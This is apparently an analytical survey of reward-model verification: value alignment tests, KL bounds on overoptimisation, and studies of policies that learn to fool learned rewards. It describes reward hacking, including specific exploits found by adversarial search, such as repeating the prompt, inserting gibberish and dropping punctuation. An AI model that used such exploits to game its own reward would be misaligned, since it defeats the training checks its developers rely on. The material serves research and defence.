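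Kezins and colleagues say that it is fundamentally impossible to turn a violating point back into a full text, because one vector compresses the whole message. A result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, qualifies this. They proved that in models that read text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, two different texts can have exactly the same final vector only for a set of weights that random starting weights followed by ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also compared billions of pairs of texts in six models and found no two with the same vector. The final vector of a real text therefore identifies that text in principle, but most violating points can't be turned back into text because no text produces them.

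These results make the closed-form method more useful as a narrow check on the final layer than as a guarantee of safety. An UNSAT answer would prove that the final layer misses no text whose vector falls inside the box, including untested ones. A SAT answer disproves this, and engineers then have to look for real texts that explain the answer. In this study, they already had some among the examples used to draw the boxes.

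The formula also applies to a reward model whose final layer computes a weighted sum. Without the sigmoid, the rewards in the two-coordinate example range from −0.5 at the worst corner to 2 × 2 − 0 − 1 = 3 at the best. An engineer could build one box of refusals and another of answers that comply with dangerous requests, then compare the lowest reward in the first box with the highest in the second. If the lowest refusal reward is larger, every refusal in the first box outranks every answer in the second. This test is stricter than necessary because it also compares responses to different prompts, whose scores may contain different constants. The result applies only while the policy's responses stay inside the boxes, and an engineer can check this for each new response during training.

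## A short test that settles a reward function in every state

The final layer of a text classifier computes a weighted sum of numbers that have no stated meaning. When the numbers have known meanings, a short test can verify much more. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) shows how to check an agent's reward function with such a test and conclude that the agent will behave acceptably in every state of its environment, including states that aren't in the test. This conclusion assumes that the agent acts optimally for its own reward, and that its reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features. Learned rewards often violate the second assumption, and experiments show that they can then fail badly.

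### Alignment as a limit on lost value

The agent is in one of a set of states, such as the squares of a grid, and each action leads to a next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The value of a policy from state s is the expected total reward starting from s, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, which keeps the total finite.

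Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can reach from s under the human's reward, and let V(s) be the value of the agent's policy, also under the human's reward. The agent is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if this holds with ε = 0. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent whose reward is always twice the human's is exactly aligned. Good behaviour on average is not enough, because the limit applies to each state separately.

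### Why the acceptable weights have flat boundaries

Suppose the human's reward is a weighted sum of k features, with weights w. Let Φ(s, a) list the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. The value of taking a is then w · Φ(s, a), meaning each weight times its total, added up. If a is the best action in s and b is any other, the human's weights satisfy

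w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The test replaces w with the agent's weights w′ in each inequality. Each inequality holds only if w′ lies on the correct side of a plane through the origin. If w′ satisfies them all, no single departure from the human's policy would raise the agent's own score in any state. By a standard theorem, the human's policy is then optimal for the agent. Because the inequalities are strict, it is also the only optimal policy, so an agent that acts optimally must follow it in every state. Weights of zero correctly fail the test, because an agent with no preferences might do anything.

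This argument holds only when each state has a single best action. Brown and colleagues also state the result for states where the best actions tie, but it can fail in that case. Suppose an agent can go straight to C, worth 2 to the human, or to a junction that leads to A or B, worth 1 each. A test built on the policy that would pick A at the junction compares C only with A. An agent that assigns rewards of 1 to A, 10 to B and 2 to C passes this test and then goes to B.

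### A question about mud

A delivery robot crosses paved and muddy squares. The human's reward is −1 for each paved square and −2.5 for each muddy one, with no discounting. The tester asks which of two routes scores higher under the robot's reward: six paved squares, or four paved squares and one muddy one. The human prefers the first, by −6 to −6.5. If the robot's weights are p for paved and m for muddy, it agrees when 6p > 4p + m, or

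2p − m > 0

This answer settles every choice, on a map of any size, in which a detour adds two paved squares for each muddy square it avoids. If a detour adds 100 paved squares to avoid 50 muddy ones, the condition is 100p − 50m > 0, which is the same inequality multiplied by 50.

If the detour around one muddy square is three paved squares long, the human would rather cross the mud, for a reward of −2.5 instead of −3, so the robot's weights should satisfy m − 3p > 0. A robot with weights of −1 for paving and −4 for mud answers the first question correctly but this one wrongly. Together, the two inequalities confine the weights to a wedge in which mud is between two and three times as bad as paving.

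The tester can skip questions whose answers follow from these two inequalities. Adding them gives −p > 0, so the robot prefers shorter paved routes. Adding that result to the first inequality gives p − m > 0, so the robot will accept a detour of one paved square around one muddy square. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove every question whose answer follows from the others. In one of their grids, where an agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two questions were enough.

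### The number of questions

The main theorem covers four kinds of access to the agent. If the tester can read the agent's weights, one query is enough. If the tester can ask for the reward in chosen states, k answers give k equations, which determine the weights. If the agent reports only values, the tester needs at most k(d + 1) answers, where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. If the tester can ask which of two trajectories (sequences of states) has the higher reward, the number of randomly chosen comparisons needed to describe the acceptable region accurately grows only logarithmically.

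None of these numbers depends directly on the number of states. With ten features, ten reward values are enough for a hundred states or a billion. The tester still has to compute the human's best policy and the feature totals for every state, but only once, because the same test works for any agent.

Brown and colleagues ran the tests on agents they knew to be misaligned, in random grids of various sizes. The tests based on weights and on trajectory comparisons rejected all of these agents.

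### When the tester sees only actions

Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can observe only an agent's actions, and the agent may choose them at random, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment. An agent that occasionally takes a wrong action may take none while the tester is watching, so a clean record supports only a bound on the error rate, such as the one the 3/n rule gives.

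They therefore compared three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to ask for an action. The first picks states where the best action is much better than the average action. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward stayed equally simple. The second picks states along trajectories that would be especially useful for teaching the reward, and it caught nearly all the misaligned agents. The third picks the states behind the non-redundant planes. It needed the fewest questions but passed more misaligned agents than the second.

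The researchers also used a driving simulator to study the case where a person cannot write down their reward function. An algorithm asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, estimates the weights in their reward function and keeps a short list of the questions as a test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions, chosen from 100. Using more than 50 comparisons brought little improvement. The researchers counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much longer list of comparisons, so the experiment shows that six questions can replace a long questionnaire, but it did not measure how the cars would drive.

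In a pilot study, the researchers supplied the preferences themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They judged each reward by one trajectory it produced. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

### Two environments for an infinite family

Another theorem does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum. It covers all environments that have the same states and human reward, even if their actions and where those actions lead differ. A tester who can build environments needs only two to verify ε-alignment in all of them.

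The tester rescales the human's reward so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In both environments, the agent can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Suppose a state has a reward of 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The agent should stay in the first environment, where α is 0.55, and gamble in the second, where α is 0.65. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for that state is between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets α separately for each state in the same way.

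If the learned reward is off by at most δ in every state, the value of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). The agent may overvalue its own policy by this much and undervalue the human's best policy by the same amount, so the loss from choosing its own is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1, compared with a best possible total of 10.

Each query in Brown and colleagues' two-query test requires a complete policy, with an action for every state, so a million states would require about two million answers. The proof must also exclude an agent whose reward is the same everywhere, because such an agent could give the right answers by chance.

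### What carries the result to untested states

The two theorems extend a test's results in different ways. The two-environment test covers every state, so it doesn't need to extrapolate from one state to another. It relies on optimal behaviour to predict what the agent will do when the same states are connected differently. The shorter test extrapolates to untested states by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features. An untested state combines the same features in a new way, and each feature has the same weight in every state.

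This fails if the human cares about something not on the list of features. If the delivery robot's features count only paved and muddy squares, a paved square with a toddler on it is worth −1, like any other paved square, so the robot can pass the test and still drive over the toddler.

Brown and colleagues call the shared weighted sum their biggest assumption, but say the features can be as complicated as necessary and can come from a neural network whose last layer computes the sum. As with the text classifiers, the test would then verify only the last layer. Suppose the network recognises mud by its brown colour and treats snow-covered mud as paving. The robot will drive into the mud even if the weights are perfect. The test can't detect this error if the tester describes the routes with the same faulty features.

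They also point to methods that let a robot detect when its features do not explain a person's feedback and request new features. These methods help only if the feedback includes a case where the missing feature matters. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats a person's requirements as a sample from a larger population and studies how well a system that meets the observed requirements meets the rest. The conclusion depends on how the sample was drawn, as it does for an ordinary test set.

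### Learned rewards that mislead a new policy

A neural network that learns a reward from comparisons may rely on the wrong features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

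| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward gave its own poor policy a higher score than the good one, so policy training was not at fault. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the two positions instead of a shorter distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

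A policy trained alongside a reward model can hide such faults. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suggest that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good running, so the reward model learned little about how an untrained robot could progress from clumsy movements to running well.

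A learned reward model can be unsafe to extrapolate even when the true reward is simple. The true reward in HalfCheetah is a weighted sum of forward speed and a penalty for effort, the form that Brown and colleagues assume. A model limited to those two features would have learned only two weights, and the same weights would have applied to clumsy and skilled movements. But the actual reward model was a network with two layers of 256 units, which could give almost any score to movements missing from the data.

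The other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, with reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, and the reward models gave some of its squares falsely high scores. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowers the false scores as long as the models make different errors, an assumption also behind the Aurora experiments.

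Training a new policy is a useful check because it produces inputs that the first policy never did. But the check needs an independent way to judge the new policy, and a third policy may find a fault that the second missed. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that averaging may not help as much at a larger scale.

### Checking the reasons for a score

A tester can also look for faults before any policy encounters them by examining why a reward model gives a familiar state its score. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a car whose training data include pedestrians with dogs but no dogs alone. For a scene with both, the explanation attributes 0.25 of the score to the pedestrian, 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, and only 0.15 to the dogs. From this, a tester can infer that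 the car may not stop for a stray dog.

The same researchers tested this method in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023). When the tester rejects an explanation, the program offers another from a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester picks the better explanation, and the program updates the reward. The explanations in the table below use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes as each feature changes. All the test environments contained situations missing from the training data.

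| Task | Average reward without explanations | With ranked explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

Adding trajectories from the same source eventually stopped helping, because they contained no information about the new situations. The type of explanation also mattered. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each feature affects the score but not in which direction, lowered the result for people and dogs to −15.6, far worse than with no explanations.

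Value alignment verification can check behaviour in situations absent from training if the tester can list the environment's states, since the planes cover all of them. Mahmud and colleagues object that it cannot, which is too strong for such an environment but fair for a new one. If the test comes from a map without lava, for example, no plane limits the weight on lava. An explanation can show that weight even in a scene without lava, provided that lava is on the list of features.

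The best theoretical result for explanations again requires the reward to be a weighted sum. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, which is the same in every state, so one correct explanation from the tester determines the reward everywhere. A neural network's gradient can change from state to state, so an acceptable explanation in one state guarantees nothing about another. The formal guarantees also don't allow for mistakes by the tester, which the researchers leave to future work. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that inspecting a reward model can create a false sense of security, because the methods may miss a fault.

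Explaining a reward by its features also requires features that a person can recognise. A tester can judge a weight on "dogs" but not one on the 1,172nd coordinate of a learned vector. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead explains a reward by contrasting trajectories. A model standing in for a person became better at predicting the reward of unseen trajectories after training on these explanations. For language reward models, *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes a verbal explanation, then adds the supposed cause to one response, removes it from another and checks whether the scores change as predicted.

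## Language reward models: what held-out accuracy says about optimised responses

Engineers usually judge a language reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside its training data that it ranks as people did. By early 2025 the best models had reached 95% or more on RewardBench, a standard collection of such comparisons. How much this accuracy implies about a policy's responses during training depends on how far the policy has moved from the test distribution. Short derivations give the limits of this inference, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how it can fail in practice.

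### From test error to error under a new policy

Let e(y) be 1 if the reward model scores response y badly wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let t(y) be the probability of y under the test distribution and π(y) its probability under the new policy, with the same prompts. The average error under the policy is

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ (π(y)/t(y)) × t(y) e(y) ≤ M × (average error under the test distribution)

where M is the largest density ratio π(y)/t(y) of any response. If the average error was 0.1% and no response has become more than 10 times as likely, the error under the policy is at most 1%. If the policy can produce a badly scored response that the test distribution never produces, M is infinite and the bound is useless.

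Held-out accuracy is measured on pairs of responses, which weakens the bound. If both responses in a pair come from the new policy, the pair's density ratio can be as high as M². A reward model with 95% held-out accuracy misranks 5% of held-out pairs, so the bound on its error rate under the new policy reaches 100% once M² is 20, or M is about 4.5.

Density ratios for text easily exceed that. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely (1.1^100).

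### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the n samples come from the test distribution, and the reward model gives absurdly high scores to a set of bad responses with total probability q = 1/100,000 under that distribution. A test of 10,000 responses contains 0.1 of these on average, so it has about a 90% chance of containing none.

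Best-of-n can return a bad response only if at least one of the n samples is bad. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq

which is 0.064% for n = 64, 1% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 100,000. The left-hand side is the exact probability if the bad responses get the highest scores of all, because any that appears is then selected.

This bound can support a guarantee if somebody can recognise a badly wrong score. If testers draw 10,000 responses from the same source and find no badly wrong scores, the 3/n rule puts q below 0.03% with 95% confidence, so best-of-64 returns a badly scored response less than 2% of the time.

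Selection makes good responses more likely in the same way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how well a model covers the best responses using C, the expected number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts. If the reward is correct, best-of-n fails to return an optimal response with probability at most C/n. With C = 6, 600 samples reduce the failure probability to at most 1%. If the reward model is flawed, 600 samples can also make a bad response up to 600 times as likely.

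### What a KL limit allows

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the density ratio is not capped at some number n. Engineers usually discourage large changes by measuring the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy is taken as the test distribution t, this is the average of ln(π(y)/t(y)) over responses y from the new policy π. Because it is an average, it can stay small while a few responses become far more likely.

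Let q be the probability of the bad set before training and p its probability afterwards. Sorting all responses into two groups, bad and other, can only reduce the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. This leaves KL ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2, or

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

For q = 0.00001, ln(1/q) is about 11.5, so the bound is 15% at a KL of 1 and 93% at a KL of 10. Solving the first inequality numerically gives tighter limits of 12% and 90%. A policy can reach these limits by raising the probability of every bad response by one factor and lowering the probability of every other response by another. A KL of 1 therefore allows a failure that happened once in 100,000 responses to happen about once in eight.

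Best-of-n sampling is much safer than the worst policy with the same KL divergence from the sampling distribution. Its divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. If 1 in 100,000 samples is bad, the best of 1,000 is bad at most 1% of the time, but a policy known only to have a KL divergence of 5.9 could give bad responses up to 57% of the time.

In practice engineers rarely set a hard limit. They subtract a penalty of β × KL from the reward, where β is a constant. As Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, set out, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

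(probability under the starting policy) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose all bad responses get the same score and all other responses get a score lower by s. The odds of a bad response then rise by a factor of e^(s/β). With β = 0.1, an s of only 1.15 raises the share of bad responses from 1 in 100,000 to about half of what the policy writes.

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, a basic training method, can need exponentially many steps even with a correct reward and a good starting policy. The probability of the best responses first collapses while the average reward rises, and a KL penalty strong enough to prevent this would rule out a near-optimal policy. They propose measuring the KL divergence from the most recent policy instead, and resetting this reference repeatedly. This makes training more efficient, but the penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move from the responses that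 testers examined. If each of 20 rounds at most doubles the probability of any response, the overall density ratio can still reach about a million.

### Overoptimisation

These bounds describe the worst case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what usually happens. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

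They fitted two curves to the change in gold score, with d = √KL:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and would lose the whole gain at a KL of 16. An engineer can't use the curves to decide in advance when to stop training with a new reward model, because fitting them requires gold scores, and there is no gold model for real human preferences.

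*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with newer models. In its summarisation experiments, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards chance (50%) as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point. The gold score peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell. At a KL of 100, the bound on p is below 100% only if the total probability of bad responses was below about 10^−44 before training, which no test could establish.

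The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained policy's response to a human-written one. The first three columns are for summaries, and the last two are for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

| | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
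| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Ordinary training worked very well for summaries with the largest model, so overoptimisation does not always happen. On AlpacaFarm, however, ordinary training left both policies worse than they were before training.

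SignCert-PO is Ono and colleagues' own method. For each prompt, training compares several responses and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The method computes how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to put a response on the other side of the average:

radius = |score − average score| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the vector that the final layer receives for the response, and h̄ is the group's average vector. A lead of 0.5 and a distance of 10 give a radius of 0.05. Responses with a small radius have less influence on training, and training pushes those with the smallest radii in the opposite direction.

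The radius is exact, but it applies to changes in the weights, not to unseen texts. A bad response that the reward model scores far above the average can have a large radius and keep nearly all its influence. The method also needs the KL penalty. When the penalty was very small, the gold score collapsed whether or not the method was used. The researchers chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, and engineers who depend on human judgement would need expensive human ratings instead.

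### Rewording the test set

Testers can also look for faults before policy optimisation exposes them. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to the RewardBench comparisons. Some imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or speech recognition mistakes. Others are deliberately odd, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, or adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. All are meant to leave the correct ranking unchanged.

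In tests of ten leading reward models, both small and large ones lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Held-out accuracy was therefore a poor guide even to which model would be most accurate under these changes. Other changes hardly affected how models ranked responses but shifted their scores a lot, which can destabilise training.

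Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the human rating of response y and y′ is a paraphrase, the training loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10 in most experiments. The table compares this model with one that lacks the second term.

| Type of comparison | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With paraphrase term, original text | With paraphrase term, changed text |
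|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra term helped against many changes that look nothing like paraphrases, but the drops in accuracy are smaller partly because the new model was less accurate on the original text. For chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 of which came from this lower accuracy. For safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the changed text.

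The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and an AI judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of cases. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the training paraphrases, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

The 28 changes came from people who had no particular reward model in mind, whereas a policy in training adapts to the one it has. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a policy to attack. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model r1 and a second one, r2. If a response scores above the target's average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the attacker receives

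r1(y) − λ r2(y)

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a lower reward. The attacker thus learns to write responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes, which are probably bad.

An attack succeeds if the target ranks the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 cases per method. For comparison, the researchers tried a policy they had trained against the reward model for too long.

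| Target reward model | Adv-RM succeeds | Overtrained policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

All three models were among the top models on RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

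These percentages show that, for most prompts, a search can find a bad response that scores highly. They don't measure the error rate in normal use. A successful search produces a counterexample, as a verifier does when it returns SAT, but a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, as UNSAT would.

Automatic judges can miss such failures. People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target successful, while a 405-billion-parameter Llama model classified 24% as successful. Experiments that rely on a gold model or an AI judge may therefore understate the problem.

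A reward model can also score good responses too low. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for both kinds of error without a second reward model. To find an underrated good response, REFORM starts with a policy that writes good responses. At each step, it selects from the policy's most likely tokens one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find an overrated bad response, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and selects tokens that raise the reward.

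The method assumes that this steering doesn't turn a good response into a bad one, or the reverse. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two language models. REFORM was better than simpler methods at finding underrated good responses, but prompting a language model or changing words at random already found many overrated bad ones.

### Training on the failures

Both groups then retrained the reward models on what they had found. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in which the attacker's response was the rejected one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the old one.

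The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on RewardBench, 83.3% before the extra training and 84.0% after it, but differed greatly in how much optimisation they could withstand. This is the clearest evidence here that held-out accuracy can miss the property that matters.

In the experiments with a gold model, the method improved the best policy only slightly and mainly delayed the decline. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

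REFORM concentrates on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. For one dataset, this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these are differences of three and nine pairs, which could be due to chance. On average, the new models lost less accuracy than the original models when the researchers padded responses or repeated or misspelled harmful words, but not when they used capital letters.

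Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim the result is robust to every change, since no search through text can list all the failures. They expect real guarantees to need methods that work on internal representations. As with the text safety classifiers, someone would then have to show that the relevant texts fall inside the verified regions.

### Ensembles

Another defence is to train several reward models and trust a score only if they agree. This protects less than it would if the models' errors were independent, in which case three models that each overrated a random 1 in 100,000 responses would all overrate only 1 in 10^15. Networks share errors, as the work on Aurora showed, and training rewards a policy for finding the shared ones. Ono and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier finding that policies still exploit features that every model overvalues.

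In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in three of the five columns above. Its members were smaller than the single model, to keep the total size similar, but larger members did not help the Pythia policy. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, report a similar result on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where a single reward model averaged 42.7% and three ways of combining an ensemble averaged 41.1% to 41.9%.

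Lochab and Zhang's alternative reached 46.0%. They add a small network that takes the vector from the reward model's last layer and learns which scores are plausible for that vector. The network then moves an implausible score to a more plausible value. It needs less than 3% extra parameters, but it cannot tell a good response from a bad one if the transformer gives both the same vector.

Disagreement is still useful as a warning sign. Bukharin and colleagues found that it had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05) among ordinary responses, but a strong negative correlation (−0.70) among the attacker's responses. Penalising disagreement throughout training therefore adds mostly noise at first, and the penalty becomes informative only once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

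### Guarantees that need coverage of one good policy

Learning theory offers a more formal version of the same caution. Its guarantees depend on coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses of a policy. For one prompt, Barla and colleagues measure the coverage of a policy π* by

C* = Σ π*(y)² / t(y)

where t is now the distribution that produced the training responses. This is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, so lower is better. A policy that always gives a response found in half of the data has C* = 2. A policy that always gives our 1-in-100,000 response has C* = 100,000.

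A method that simply maximises the estimated reward may pick any policy, so its guarantee depends on the worst value of C* over all policies. A pessimistic method lowers its reward estimate where data are scarce, so it doesn't choose a rare response just because chance made the estimate too high. Its guarantee then depends only on C* for the good policy we compare the result with.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It splits the comparisons into several groups and trains one policy on each. The final probability of a response is the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. A response therefore becomes likely only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability.

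They prove that, with N comparisons, the result falls short of any policy π* by at most about

√(C* × e^R × X × A² / N)

where R is the range of the true reward, X the number of possible prompts and A the number of possible responses. The theorem needs X and A to be finite, which is true of text of limited length but doesn't help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so N would have to exceed 10^1,000. Barla and colleagues name an extension beyond this setting as the most important open problem.

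After training with PEPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. With the standard method, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Here too, held-out data was a poor guide, because stopping where the held-out loss was lowest did not select the best version.

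Even a practical version of the theorem would guarantee only the quality of the final policy. The scores of rare responses could still be wrong, as long as the method did not rely on them.

### A bound that assumes the new tasks are similar

*VeriBound* makes a more direct claim about unseen inputs. It concerns process reward models, which judge each step of a chain of reasoning as correct or incorrect. Kamoi and colleagues had trained such models on steps that two formal tools, Z3 and Isabelle, had checked automatically, and the models also improved on tasks that these tools can't check. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain this with a bound:

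error on new tasks ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + terms for limited data

Δ is the share of labels that the tools get wrong, and L measures how sharply the model's output can change with its input. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new steps, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of steps. The tools check the training labels but don't prove anything about the reward model.

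The bound depends almost entirely on D. Suppose the training steps are in symbolic notation and the new ones are in ordinary English. Symbolic steps then have a probability near 1 under the training distribution and near 0 under the new one, so D is close to 1 and the bound allows an error of about 100%. The theorem is therefore least informative about transfer between different tasks, which it is meant to explain.

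D also compares only the steps, not their labels, so the proof needs the further assumption that a step has the same correct label wherever it appears. This assumption may fail, because a step such as "So n must be even" may be right in one problem and wrong in another.

Rahman and Alsharari give no method for measuring D. They report a bound of 0.252 for D = 0.30, but the bound in their theorem would be at least 0.30, because it adds only nonnegative terms to D. They mention adjustable weights on the terms with D and L in their experiments, which may explain the lower figure, but the theorem has no such weights.

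A KL limit in policy training would bound D, because D is at most √(KL/2). This bound is 0.71 at a KL of 1, and it does not restrict D at a KL of 2 or more.

### What can be proved for every text

Some properties of a reward model hold without any assumption about distributions. Lochab and Zhang describe the usual last step as a linear layer, so the score is w · h + b, where h is the final vector. In many language models, including the Llama family, h comes from RMS normalisation, which divides a vector x with d entries by the square root of the average of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a fixed gain g.

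After the division, the average squared entry is 1, so the vector's length is √d. (A small constant in the formula, which prevents division by zero, can only make it shorter.) For example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13), with length √2. The gains can be moved onto the weights, which gives w∘g, the list of each weight times its gain. A weighted sum is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

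|score| ≤ ‖w∘g‖ × √d + |b|

With d = 4,096, ‖w∘g‖ = 0.5 and b = 0, every score lies between −32 and 32, apart from rounding errors. This holds for any text, including gibberish and anything a future policy may write. Calculating these bounds takes one line of arithmetic, however large the transformer is.

The bound gives no information about ranking, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves the bound unchanged but reverses the model's ranking of every pair.

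Engineers can also make scores invariant to some changes in the text. One of Wu and colleagues' changes replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look identical. If a program converts these back before the reward model receives the text, the replacement cannot affect any score. The same approach works for extra spaces around punctuation, but not for paraphrases, because no program converts all sentences with the same meaning into one standard form.

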